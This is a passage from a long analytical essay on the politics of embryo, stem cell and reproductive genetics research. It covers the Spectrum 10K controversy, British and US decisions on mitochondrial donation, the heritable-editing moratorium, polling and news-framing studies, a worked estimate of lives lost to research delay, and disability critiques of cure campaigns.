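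Autistic critics, some of them in a campaign called Boycott Spectrum 10K, objected that the team had not properly consulted autistic people about the study's goals. They also worried that other researchers might use shared data to look for a "cure", or to develop prenatal screening that would lead to fewer autistic people being born. Baron-Cohen could not fully resolve this concern by explaining his own intentions, because he could not control what later scientists did with published results.

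The same uncertainty made consent difficult. According to the Health Research Authority's official summary, *Spectrum 10K*, the study was due to run for ten years. Someone who gave a saliva sample in 2021 could not have known every way researchers might later use it.

On 10 September, less than three weeks after the launch, the team paused recruitment. In the Autism Research Centre's *Statement Sept 10th 2021*, the team promised not to analyse the data it already had until it had consulted autistic people and their families, which it expected to take several months. The funder and the sponsors supported the pause, as did the National Autistic Society, a prominent charity, in *Spectrum 10K* (2021).

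No regulator had ordered the halt. *Spectrum 10K gets green light from ethics agency*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, reports that the Health Research Authority finished reviewing the complaints in 2022 and upheld its earlier approval. The team still went ahead with the consultation, which an outside firm, Hopkins Van Mil, ran with an autistic co-leader, Leneh Buckle, and the Cambridge researchers. According to Hopkins Van Mil's *Spectrum 10K Phase 2 Report*, 130 people, chosen from 429 applicants, helped design the consultation.

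Between March and May 2023, the organisers surveyed autistic people, parents and carers, and held webinars and drop-in sessions. Hundreds of people took part. The study's official summary puts the number of autistic people in Britain at about 700,000, so the volunteers may not have been typical. The findings were due later that year but did not appear. *Spectrum 10K* (2024), by the autistic-led organisation Autistic Ltd, reported that Wellcome had extended the project to January 2026 without more funding.

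On 30 January 2025, the team published the consultation report and closed the study. The Transmitter reported that the team had decided it no longer needed to collect data to meet the study's goals. In its closing statement, *Spectrum 10K*, the Autism Research Centre says its next studies will use existing genetic and health registers.

Autistic Ltd's *Closing Spectrum 10K* (2025) called the study's closure "a victory for autistic advocacy". That seems fair with regard to collecting DNA. The official reason for the closure was that other data were available, but by then the study had been on hold for more than three years because of its critics. The critics had much less effect on genetic research into autism generally. In reply to Autistic Ltd's announcement, one reader wrote that "there is still danger". People whose DNA is already in a register can't stop a new study by refusing to send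 in a sample.

### A criminal law and a boycott

The German ban applies to every laboratory in the country and has lasted more than 35 years, while the British pause applied only to one team, which had agreed to it. Another team with ethical approval could have started a similar study during the pause.

Spectrum 10K needed thousands of autistic volunteers, so autistic people could seriously damage the study by boycotting it. German activists lacked that power because embryo research depends on fertility patients for its material, and disabled people can't stop it by refusing to take part. The activists needed a law, and to get one they needed the support of parties and churches that had their own reasons to want it.

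The autistic campaigners' demand was also easier to grant. Wellcome and the university could agree that autistic people deserved a say in research about them without deciding whether the genetics of autism was worth studying. German disability groups had their clearest success on a similar issue, when they opposed research on people who could not consent. A complete ban on embryo research required politicians to decide what an embryo was owed, and the disability movement was one of many groups trying to influence that decision.

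## Mitochondrial donation: allowed in Britain, blocked in the United States

In 2015 Britain and the United States made opposite decisions about mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. It gives a woman who carries a mitochondrial disease a better chance of having a healthy child who is genetically her own. Parliament voted to allow the treatment in February, and in December Congress stopped the FDA from considering any trial of it. Families in both countries had the same reasons to want it, and there were more of them in the United States. Researchers at Newcastle University estimated that women at risk of passing on these diseases had about 150 births a year in Britain and almost 800 in the United States.

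### The disease and the treatment

Children inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of disease caused by faults in this DNA at about one birth in 5,000. Depending on the fault, a child may go blind, develop heart disease or die young, and there is no cure.

Every cell has many copies of mitochondrial DNA. In some women all the copies are faulty, so all their children inherit the fault, though not all become ill. In others only some copies are faulty, and the proportion varies widely between eggs. A clinic can often help these women by testing several embryos and transferring one with a low proportion of faulty copies. Testing can't help a woman whose copies are all faulty, and it rarely helps one with a very high proportion. Either woman could use a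 donor's egg, but the child would not be genetically hers.

The Newcastle team uses a method called pronuclear transfer. An embryologist fertilises the patient's egg and a healthy donor's egg, usually with sperm from the patient's partner. For some hours afterwards, the DNA from egg and sperm stays in two separate packets, the pronuclei. The embryologist takes the pronuclei out of the donor's egg, discards them, and puts in the pair from the patient's egg. The embryo grows for five or six days before a doctor places it in the patient's womb.

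A few of the patient's mitochondria travel with the pronuclei, so some faulty DNA may still reach the child. Each use of the method also destroys a fertilised egg, which matters to people who believe life begins at fertilisation. A related technique moves the nuclear DNA before fertilisation, so it does not destroy a fertilised egg.

### How Britain allowed it

The 2008 law that settled the dispute over hybrid embryos banned placing a genetically altered embryo in a womb. It also let ministers exempt techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease through regulations, and scientists in Newcastle were already working on one such technique.

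Ministers then spent several years collecting advice. The HFEA convened expert panels on safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if research showed it to be safe and effective enough. After a public consultation, the HFEA agreed its advice to the government in March 2013, according to *A national perspective on prenatal testing for mitochondrial disease*. Most respondents to the government's 2014 consultation on draft regulations opposed them, but ministers went ahead.

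Liz Curtis set up the Lily Foundation in 2007, after her baby daughter Lily died of a mitochondrial disease. The foundation campaigned for the regulations with the Muscular Dystrophy Campaign, which had helped fund the Newcastle research. Sharon Bernardi, a Sunderland woman who had lost seven children, often spoke to the press. Wellcome, a medical charity, paid for much of the laboratory work and also lobbied for the regulations. In an article published by Wellcome, a mother whose younger daughter is ill says the treatment gives children like hers "the option of not passing on" a cruel disease.

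These families asked for much less than the American stem cell campaigners had. They wanted permission for one treatment that scientists had already developed, and they didn't have to predict cures for dozens of conditions.

The Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 in a free vote on 3 February 2015. Three weeks later the Lords backed them by 280 to 48. The Catholic Church objected to destroying embryos, the Church of England thought the vote premature, and other opponents feared that designer babies would follow. The regulations cover only mitochondria, and starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been edited is still a crime.

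Clinics still could not offer the treatment. The HFEA waited for another scientific review, which recommended it only for women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help, as the Progress Educational Trust explains. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and still decides each patient's case separately. Only people at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease are eligible, according to the HFEA.

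By 2025 the regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided, according to McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*. The clinic had already done most of the selecting, so these approvals don't necessarily mean the regulator was lenient. Of 196 women referred to the clinic, only 36 had reached the application stage.

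### The first eight children

The Newcastle team published its results in July 2025. Hyslop and colleagues compared women who had mitochondrial donation with women who had embryo testing at the same clinic:

| | Mitochondrial donation | Embryo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose eggs the clinic fertilised | 22 | 39 |
| Women with a confirmed pregnancy | 8 (36%) | 16 (41%) |
| Children born | 8, with one pregnancy continuing | 18 |
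| Faulty copies in the babies' blood | Undetectable to 16% | Undetectable to 7% (10 children tested) |

Seven women had the eight children, who include identical twins, according to Newcastle Hospitals. The oldest was just over two at the time, Scientific American reported, and all were developing normally. Five had had no health problems. One had muscle jerks that stopped without treatment, one had a urinary infection, and one had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which doctors treated successfully. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the technique had contributed to these problems, because IVF and the mothers' illnesses can also affect a child's health.

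The standard test detected no faulty copies in five of the babies. The other three had levels of 5, 12 and 16 percent. These levels are reassuring because the risk of symptoms rises when the level exceeds about 60 percent, but nobody knows why two of them were that high. In 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, the level never exceeded 3.9 percent, which suggests that the faulty copies can multiply later. In a separate trial of the related technique for infertility, 40 to 60 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in one of six babies came from the mother. Hyslop and colleagues therefore describe the treatment as reducing the risk of disease, and want doctors to keep monitoring the children.

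The wait for data annoyed critics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* points out that the Guardian had reported the first births in 2023 without saying how many. A 2026 review, *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, still cites only the same eight births from the Newcastle method.

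Elsewhere, clinics have begun selling the technique to older women who have no mitochondrial disease, a use British law doesn't allow. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* investigation, mentions a clinic in Kyiv whose packages start at $7,400. The evidence that the technique helps with infertility is very weak. In a 2023 study with no comparison group, six of 25 women gave birth. Mary Herbert, one of the scientists behind the Newcastle births, called it fundamentally wrong to sell the treatment without supporting data.

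### A clause in the FDA's budget

American regulators were considering the treatment too. FDA advisers discussed possible trials in February 2014, and the agency asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, whether they would be ethical. In February 2016 the institute concluded that trials could be ethical if doctors at first transferred only male embryos, since men don't pass on their mitochondria. But two months earlier Congress had added a clause, or rider, to the FDA's budget that prevented the agency from acting on the advice.

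The rider is now section 734 of a November 2025 spending law, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*. It bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for a trial in which someone has "intentionally created or modified" a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. A trial can normally start 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects, so these trials might have gone ahead if the FDA had simply not responded. The rider prevents this by treating the application as never received.

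The rider is written as a funding restriction, like the Dickey-Wicker clause, but it effectively bans trials, because even a privately funded clinic needs the FDA's permission to start one. Laboratory work that doesn't lead to a pregnancy remains legal.

In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy whose mother had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. Zhang's team had created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang that such research could not legally proceed in the United States.

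Removing the rider looked possible in 2019, after the Democrats won the House. In May a House subcommittee left it out of the draft budget. But six months earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and dropping the rider could easily have looked like permission to do the same in America. The full committee restored it in June. The United Mitochondrial Disease Foundation, the main American charity for these patients, had supported research into mitochondrial donation, but American families don't seem to have campaigned on the scale that British families did.

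Congress has renewed the rider every year. The House kept it in the 2027 budget bill it passed on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). With that budget still unfinished in the autumn, Congress passed a stopgap funding bill to last until 11 December (Marcia Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its own bills.

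### Why the two countries differed

Abortion politics explains part of the difference. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican whose subcommittee wrote the rider, opposes abortion, and his party has defended the rider since. But a committee with a Democratic majority restored it in 2019, and it remained in place in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Concern for fertilised eggs is unlikely to have motivated many of those Democrats.

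The rider's wording was probably a bigger obstacle. Because it covers both mitochondrial donation and embryo editing, a legislator who wants to help a few hundred families has to vote to weaken what many people consider the ban on designer babies. Combining two kinds of cloning in one bill had caused similar trouble. British MPs could vote on mitochondrial disease alone because the 2008 law had already separated it from other genetic changes.

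Parliamentary procedure also helped the British families. Ministers had to win one vote in each house, and the regulations then stayed in force. American supporters would have to remove the rider from a bill that funds the whole FDA, and any later Congress could put it back.

The HFEA also made the decision easier for MPs, who could approve mitochondrial donation in principle and leave decisions about each patient to a regulator that had licensed embryo work since 1991. The FDA has no similar role on ethical questions. But Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 without an exact equivalent of the HFEA, giving the licensing to a committee that already oversaw embryo research.

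The Australian law is better evidence of patients' influence than the British vote. It is named after Maeve Hood, a girl with a mitochondrial disease, and patients there had to campaign against an existing ban. In Britain, Parliament created the power to make an exception only a year after the Lily Foundation began, and the Commons majority of 254 was too large to credit to one group of campaigners. The charities showed MPs who would benefit, but they also had a helpful law and a supportive government. In the United States, a stronger charity would still have faced the rider.

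### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing, which means editing eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that the technique isn't safe, that patients have little need for it, and that there is no ethical consensus. The groups also want stronger legal bans and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. Mitochondrial donation replaces DNA without editing it, so it appears to fall outside the groups' definition, although the American rider covers it.

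The alliance has more than 400 members, including biotechnology companies. Much of the industry works on treatments that change the DNA in a patient's body cells, and children don't inherit those changes. The three organisations acknowledge that a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in these treatments too. Their safety argument may well be right, but they also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from embryo editing, much as the biotechnology industry did with reproductive cloning.

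It is unclear when the moratorium would end. In November 2025 the three bodies insisted that heritable editing stay off-limits until there is proper governance, a compelling medical need and safety data across generations, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They want the data to come from primates first, which could easily take more than a decade because monkeys take several years to mature. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, now argue that the moratorium should last "at least the next 10 years". ASGCT, one of the three bodies, had earlier supported a moratorium with no fixed term in *Clinical Germline Gene Editing*.

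Supporters of a moratorium don't all want the same thing from it. When the geneticist Eric Lander and others proposed one in 2019, Lander stressed that the aim was to gain time to decide. The Center for Genetics and Society backed the proposal in *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, believing that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban. In 2002, Feldbaum, the biotechnology lobbyist, had suspected that supporters of a cloning moratorium also hoped it would lead to a permanent ban.

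### Patients and embryo editing

Cathy Tie, the founder of the embryo-editing company Origin Genomics, criticises the moratorium on patients' behalf. Columbia News Service's *Two Gene Editing Opponents Found They Agreed on Almost Everything* reports that Tie described emails from a woman whose mother no longer recognises her and from a father whose son is losing the ability to move. Embryo editing could not help either patient, because it has to happen before pregnancy.

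Patient groups have mostly stayed quiet. Undark's *Advocacy Groups Express Mixed Views on Embryo Editing* (2026) surveyed several American ones, and those asked about their support said they had neither funded the research nor worked with the new companies. The money has come from research foundations and investors such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who backed the company Preventive.

Pat Furlong, who founded Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy and lost two sons to Duchenne muscular dystrophy, said she would have used embryo editing "in a heartbeat". But her organisation puts people living today first, and the idea of loosening limits on federal funding for embryo research "paralyzes" her. Edward Neilan of the National Organization for Rare Disorders doubted there was much need. In 20 years of advising couples, Neilan could not remember a family that found the existing options inadequate.

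Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use embryo testing. A 2019 analysis that Undark cites estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples whom testing cannot help. Including couples who would find testing too difficult, the total was still below 100. Tie's team projected that editing could correct more than 100 embryos a year for four diseases, or over 2,500 if every high-risk couple had access to IVF and wanted it. But those projections include embryos from couples who could have used testing. Britain allows mitochondrial donation only for women whom testing is unlikely to help, which may be why patients campaigned for that treatment but have shown so little interest in embryo editing.

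Disability organisations also worry about which lives the technique would prevent. The National Council on Disability (2024), a federal advisory body, told President Biden that heritable editing had implications for disability rights and that disability advocates should help guide its use. Edward Donnell Ivy, chief medical officer of the Sickle Cell Disease Association of America, has the disease and fears that editing would move on from sickle cell to height or intelligence. Ivy said that if he were young again, he would be willing to have a child with sickle cell disease, because he has had a good life and doctors can treat the disease.

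## Which arguments moved votes and opinion

Both sides of the American stem cell dispute cited polls to claim that most of the public agreed with them. In 2001 the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation reported 65 percent support for the research, while the Catholic bishops' conference reported that 70 percent opposed funding it. The charity's pollsters asked about extra embryos "donated to research" and mentioned eight diseases and injuries that stem cells might cure. The bishops' pollsters asked about "experiments" using "live" embryos, which scientists would destroy at taxpayers' expense.

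Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, reviewed more than 150 polls on stem cell research and concluded that most Americans knew too little to have firm opinions, so either side could still win them over (Ohio State University, *As Stem-Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed And Undecided*, 2004). Patients' CURe had already benefited from this lack of firm opinions in May 1999, when its pollsters read 1,000 adults a long list of possible uses for stem cells, much as its focus groups would have suggested, and 69 percent then favoured the research. Willke (1999), in *Stem Cell Research Backed and Opposed in Polls*, contrasted this poll with a differently worded one by the Catholic bishops.

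### Putting several arguments to the same people

A February 2008 survey gives a better idea of how much each argument mattered, because the same 1,003 American adults responded to several of them. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, commissioned it. *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates* (Levin, 2008) includes the full wording. Levin was a critic of the research, and the wording of some questions favors his position.

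| What the question emphasised | For the research | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research in general, with no mention of embryos | 69% | 19% |
| The cost of the diseases it might treat | 54% | 39% |
| Unwanted embryos left over from IVF | 47% | 48% |
| The embryo as a developing human life | 33% | 62% |
| Cloned embryos, with four diseases named | 32% | 57% |
| Embryos made solely for research | 30% | 67% |

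In this survey, 54 percent of respondents agreed that the harm from the diseases outweighs the destruction of embryos, and 62 percent agreed that scientists should not destroy embryos. Those figures add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent agreed with both. Only 17 percent called themselves very familiar with stem cell research. More people thought embryonic cells had already produced treatments (32 percent) than knew that adult cells had (23 percent).

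The argument that clinics would discard surplus embryos anyway seems to have made a difference. Support was 17 points higher for using unwanted IVF embryos than for making embryos to study. Nisbet's review similarly found much less support for research on cloned embryos than on surplus ones. President Bush answered the argument by appearing with families who had adopted frozen embryos and saying that there was "no such thing as a spare embryo". But in a survey described in Scientific American's *Bush Vetoes Stem Cell Bill; Lawmakers Offer New One*, 60 percent of about 1,200 fertility patients said they would donate surplus embryos to stem cell research, and only 22 percent said they would give them to other infertile couples.

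The promise of cures won much less support for cloning than for stem cell research. A Pew Research Center survey of 2,002 adults found that 77 percent opposed scientific experimentation with human cloning and 17 percent favoured it. Among people who had followed the stem cell issue, 47 percent thought stem cell research mattered more than the potential life of the embryos, and 39 percent disagreed.

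Even on cloning, small changes in a question could change the results. In April 2002, Gallup asked about a legal ban on cloning and offered half its sample "unsure" as an answer. In that half, 39 percent supported a ban and 36 percent opposed it. In the other half, which was not offered "unsure", 53 percent supported a ban and 40 percent opposed it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Arts of Polling* adds that a month later 90 percent opposed cloning designed to produce a child, so people were probably unsure about the ban rather than about cloned babies.

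Supporters of the research also argued that public funding would bring oversight, as Arlin Adams did for fetal tissue in 1988 and Patients' CURe later did for stem cells. None of these polls tested the oversight argument separately. Opponents made the strong counterargument that funding forced taxpayers to take part in something they thought wrong. The White House used this argument to defend the 2006 veto, in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project. In Levin's survey, 61 percent agreed that taxpayers should fund reprogrammed cells and not the destruction of embryos.

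The oversight argument was stronger in Britain, which already had the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Gottweis, Metzler and Griessler's *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research Between Politics and Ethics* compares several countries and credits the public's existing trust in the HFEA with helping Britain settle its stem cell rules. The United States, Germany, Austria and Italy had to set up new ethics bodies during the dispute.

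### What newspapers printed

Poll questions show what people say when they hear an argument once. *How Words Do the Work of Politics* (Clifford and Jerit, 2013) examined whether arguments in the news had any effect. The study counted moral words in 990 New York Times articles from 1999 to 2010, including words about harm, such as "suffer" and "kill", words about purity, such as "sacred", and general moral words, such as "wrong".

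Words about harm made up 80 percent of supporters' moral language and 49 percent of opponents'. Supporters meant harm to patients, while opponents meant harm to embryos. Purity words made up less than 3 percent of the opponents' language, which is surprising for a campaign that many people regarded as religious.

Clifford and Jerit then matched the articles with seven Pew surveys from 2002 to 2009, which asked whether possible cures or the potential life of embryos mattered more. For each person, they counted the moral words printed in the week before the interview. They used a model to estimate that a typical person had a 67 percent chance of choosing cures if no such words had appeared. The chance was 77 percent with ten words from supporters, 62 percent with ten from opponents, and 73 percent with ten from each side.

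The argument for cures appears to have been about twice as persuasive, per word, as the argument for protecting embryos. But nobody randomly assigned people to read different newspapers, and most interviewees had probably not read the New York Times that week. Moral words were also most common around the time of vetoes and votes, which people also heard about from other sources.

Supporters got more coverage as well. *Framing science* (Nisbet, Brossard and Kroepsch, 2003) studied the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1975 to 2001. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (Nisbet and Markowitz, 2014) reviewed such research and reported that the major newspapers and television networks emphasised scientific progress and quoted far more supporters than opponents. Nor did the public adopt President Bush's framing of the issue, according to *President's power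 to frame stem cell views limited* (2010), a study of the three years before his first veto.

Experiments have produced less consistent results. In *Beliefs about science and news frames in audience evaluations*, people who read about a political conflict rated embryonic research as much less ethical than adult stem cell research, while those who read about scientific progress saw no difference. But in a similar experiment, *The Influence of News Frames and Science Background*, the presentation did not affect people's ratings of how ethical the research was, although science students approved of embryonic research more than other students did.

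People's existing beliefs about science may matter more than any news story. Nisbet and Markowitz combined eight American surveys from 2002 to 2010, with about 8,000 respondents. Among people who were optimistic about science and had few reservations about it, 74 percent favoured embryonic stem cell research, compared with 39 percent of those with strong reservations and little optimism. These beliefs predicted support better than party did, even after allowing for religion and views on abortion. The comparison is slightly tilted towards beliefs about science, because one of the questions was whether science pays enough attention to moral values, and someone who disliked embryo research would have had a good reason to say no.

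Nisbet and Markowitz cite studies that found party had no significant effect on support for funding between 2001 and 2003, when Republican leaders disagreed with one another. After John Kerry campaigned on the issue in 2004, voters increasingly followed their party. By gaining a presidential candidate's support, patient groups had also made it easier for Republicans to see the research as a Democratic cause.

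### What legislators responded to

*Deciding on human embryonic stem cell research* (Burgin, 2016) draws on interviews with congressional aides about the bill that Bush vetoed in 2006. The aides said that constituents' concerns, ideology and a wish to make good policy were central to how members voted, and that religious convictions, moral pressure from outside groups and personal connections to people who might benefit were also important. Aides have reasons to give flattering accounts of members' votes, but the point about personal connections fits Baptist News Global's description of the May 2005 House debate as far more personal than most.

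Personal stories don't fully explain legislators' positions. Before Orrin Hatch backed embryonic stem cell research in 2001, he had led the fight in Congress against fetal tissue transplants, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Patients with Parkinson's and diabetes had asked for both. The main difference was that the fetal tissue came from abortions, while the embryos came from fertility clinics that might discard them. The argument about surplus embryos may have allowed a senator who opposed abortion to respond to the patients.

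Opponents in Congress offered adult stem cells as an alternative. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and a doctor, called the promises made for embryonic cells misleading and said adult and cord blood cells could help patients without endangering a life, according to Vote Smart's *Burgess Attends White House Press Conference on Stem Cell Research*. In 2005 the House approved funding for research on those cells almost unanimously, The Christian Century reported. Members could therefore vote against the embryonic stem cell bill and still tell patients they had voted for cures. Even so, 50 Republicans supported both kinds of research.

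The argument for alternatives to destroying embryos became more persuasive once scientists could reprogram ordinary cells. When Levin's pollsters described the discovery, people's views on destroying embryos hardly changed, but 66 percent agreed that the debate could now end. The pollsters had told them that "people on all sides" found the new cells uncontroversial, which must have increased agreement. Still, the response suggests that opponents have kept using this argument because it lets people who are unsure about embryos avoid deciding.

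Patient groups lost some votes on grounds that had little to do with embryos. New Jersey voters rejected a stem cell bond in 2007. In Big Think, Nisbet attributed the defeat to a campaign about public accountability that united people who disliked the debt with religious conservatives who disliked the research. Swiss voters approved a law allowing embryonic stem cell research in 2004. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Stadelmann and Torgler, 2017) compared 471 of those voters with 160 members of parliament and found the politicians about 12 percentage points less likely to support the law. Every Swiss voter had received an official booklet with the text of the law, so ignorance is less likely to explain their views than those in the American polls.

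### Eugenics and the exploitation of women

Opposition also came from outside the churches. In Switzerland, Green politicians were among the least likely to support the law, and in Germany, disability activists and many Greens warned of a return to eugenics. Nisbet and Markowitz cite surveys in which Germans, Austrians and Poles supported embryo research less than other Europeans, whether they were Catholic or Protestant and however much science they knew. They attribute this to the memory of Nazi medicine. That explanation is reasonable, but the surveys can't separate a fear of eugenics from a belief that embryos deserve protection.

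People drew different conclusions from the same history. In Israel, embryonic stem cell research is legal and has never caused much political dispute. Gottweis and Prainsack (2006), in *Emotion in political discourse*, quote an Israeli bioethicist who argued that "banning research is against human dignity". German politicians had appealed to the same principle to defend their ban.

Opponents of abortion borrowed the feminist argument that research cloning would exploit women for their eggs. Tada, the disabled evangelical campaigner who met Bush in 2002, quoted James Kelly's warning that treating a single major disease with cloned cells would take eggs from "tens of millions of women". There is little sign that this argument changed many votes. The Center for Genetics and Society complained in *Stem Cell Wars* that the press in 2001 had presented the dispute as medical progress against "pro-life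 politics" and had almost entirely left out other critics.

The argument was more effective in shaping detailed rules, such as the limits on egg payments in California and Missouri. These limits required few concessions from supporters of the research and were probably popular. In Levin's survey, only 10 percent of respondents thought scientists should be able to buy and sell embryos.

### How many lives does a delay cost?

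In 2004 Daniel Perry, president of the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, appeared at the Capitol with 142 patient groups. Reason's *142 Patient Advocacy Groups Can't Be Wrong?* reports his claim that in the three years since Bush's policy, more than 4 million Americans had died of diseases that embryonic stem cell research might help. "We just can't afford to wait any longer," he said.

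Suppose that a treatment would have arrived in 2030 but a restriction delays it until 2032. People who die before 2030 would have died anyway, and people who fall ill after 2032 can get the treatment anyway. The delay costs only the lives that the treatment would have saved in those two years. Since the research may also fail, the expected loss is:

lives lost = yearly deaths × years of delay × chance that the research yields a therapy × share of deaths the therapy would prevent

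A different policy in 2001 could not have saved Perry's 4 million people, because no treatment made from the cells had yet been tested in a patient. His figure still provides a useful estimate of about 1.33 million deaths a year. The other numbers below are invented to illustrate how the result depends on them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 1.33 million | 1.33 million | 1.33 million |
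| Years of delay | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of a therapy | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of deaths prevented | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Expected lives lost | about 130 | about 6,700 | 400,000 |

Even the high estimate is a tenth of Perry's number. The policy would have led to 4 million deaths only if it had delayed by three years a therapy that was certain to prevent every one of them. The campaigner exaggerated, but the delay may still have been harmful, because 6,700 deaths would be a serious loss.

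The delay is also easy to overstate. Three years of restrictions may set a treatment back by less than three years, because much of the research could continue under Bush's policy. Estimates of the chance of a therapy should include only the chance that embryonic cells add. If reprogrammed cells would have produced the same treatment at the same time, limits on embryonic cells caused no deaths.

Combining so many diseases is also misleading. About 2.4 million Americans died each year in that period, so Perry was counting more than half of all deaths. He could only have reached that total by including heart disease or cancer. Parkinson's was the recorded cause of fewer than 20,000 deaths a year. If a treatment for it had a 10 percent chance of working, a one-year delay would cause fewer than 2,000 expected deaths, even if a working treatment prevented every Parkinson's death. A better estimate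 would do the calculation for each disease and add up the results.

But the formula counts only deaths. Parkinson's and diabetes can make life much harder for decades before they kill, and a treatment that eased the symptoms would be valuable even if nobody lived longer. Opponents who regard embryos as people would want to count the embryos too. Pollsters don't seem to have tested the argument about delay separately from the promise of cures, so it is unclear whether Perry's number persuaded anyone.

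### What the cells have done for patients

The best results so far are in type 1 diabetes. Vertex Pharmaceuticals grew insulin-producing cells from an embryonic stem cell line and infused them into a vein leading to the liver. Results from its trial, published in June 2025, covered 14 people who had dangerous episodes of low blood sugar despite good care. Twelve received the full dose at once. A year later, ten of those 12 no longer needed insulin, and none had had a severe episode since the third month.

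Two of the 14 patients died. One, who had a brain injury from before the trial, died of dementia. The other died of meningitis, which the investigator linked to the drugs that stop the body from rejecting the cells. That patient had also taken steroids that the trial prohibited. The need for these drugs is the treatment's main drawback, since most people with type 1 diabetes can manage with insulin and would be taking on a new risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some laboratories are altering the cells so that patients won't need the drugs. Vertex hoped to apply for approval in 2026, and diaTribe's *Vertex Releases New Data on Potential Cure for Type 1 Diabetes* suggested that patients might get the treatment as early as 2027.

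Results in Parkinson's disease are more preliminary. BlueRock Therapeutics, owned by Bayer, put neurons grown from embryonic stem cells into the brains of 12 patients. Results published in 2025 showed that after 18 months, the seven who received the higher dose had improved by an average of about 23 points on a 132-point movement scale, measured off medication. None developed the involuntary movements that had troubled people with fetal transplants. But the trial had no comparison group, and the early fetal transplants had also looked promising until researchers compared them with sham surgery. In 2025, BlueRock began a larger trial that compares its transplants with sham surgery.

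Diabetes campaigners were therefore right that embryonic stem cells could free some patients from insulin, but wrong about how soon. Cody Anderson, the three-year-old whose visit Orrin Hatch described on television in 2001, would now be about 28. The results do little to support the promise of treatments for other diseases, since nothing comparable has been achieved for Alzheimer's, which senators mentioned so often in 2007, or for spinal cord injuries like the one that made Christopher Reeve the best-known campaigner for the research.

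### Objections to the search for a cure

Many disability activists disliked Reeve's campaign, regardless of their views on embryos. Ouellette (2011), in *The Adult Years*, writes that they considered a cure for paralysis a worthy goal but felt that Reeve's exclusive focus on it insulted the many disabled people who cared more about injustice. One of them, Mary Johnson, objected to the belief that a disabled person's main problem is a body that isn't "whole" and that all the person needs is a cure.

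Cynthia Peters, writing about five years after Reeve's accident, thought the campaign drew attention away from problems that society already knew how to solve. She cited a 1998 Harris survey in which 29 percent of working-age disabled Americans had a job, compared with 79 percent of other Americans. Of the disabled people without jobs, 72 percent wanted to work. A third of disabled adults lived in households with incomes of $15,000 or less. John Kelly, a quadriplegic graduate student, told her that the problem for most disabled people was "poverty and oppression, not the wait for a cure".

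Tada objected to using embryos, but she was also offended that some campaigners described disabled people with phrases like "helpless victim" to win legislators' sympathy. The campaigns had good reason to use such language, since the polling suggests that patients' suffering was their best argument. But an employer who hears that life in a wheelchair is unbearable may doubt that a wheelchair user would make a good colleague.

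Reeve said it was "nice to have good equipment and access", but he thought people with his kind of injury should be able to regard it as "a temporary setback rather than a way of life". That answer is fair for himself but weaker as a reply to Peters, who was worried about public attention. Reeve could get the attention of Congress and the television networks more easily than almost any other disabled person, and he chose to direct it to research that did not cure him or anyone else with his injury before he died in 2004.

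## How the limits were drawn and what they did to research

Every limit on embryo or fetal tissue research depends on a fact that someone has to check, such as the age of an embryo or who paid for an experiment. Many rules, such as Germany's law on imported stem cells, depend on several such facts.

| What the limit turns on | Examples | What someone has to check | How it has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
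| Time | Britain's 14 days | Laboratory records of each embryo's age | Unchanged since 1990, with proposals for 28 or 30 days |
| Cut-off date | Bush's 9 August 2001; Germany's 1 January 2002 | When a scientist took the cells | Germany moved its date once; Obama dropped Bush's |
| Source | Surplus embryos only; no tissue from elective abortions | Clinic records and consent forms | Stable for embryos; tighter for American fetal tissue |
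| Purpose | Britain's list of permitted research | The scientist's stated plan | Parliament has lengthened the list |
| Funder | The Dickey-Wicker clause; the 1988 moratorium | Grant accounts | Presidents reverse each other's rules; the clause remains |
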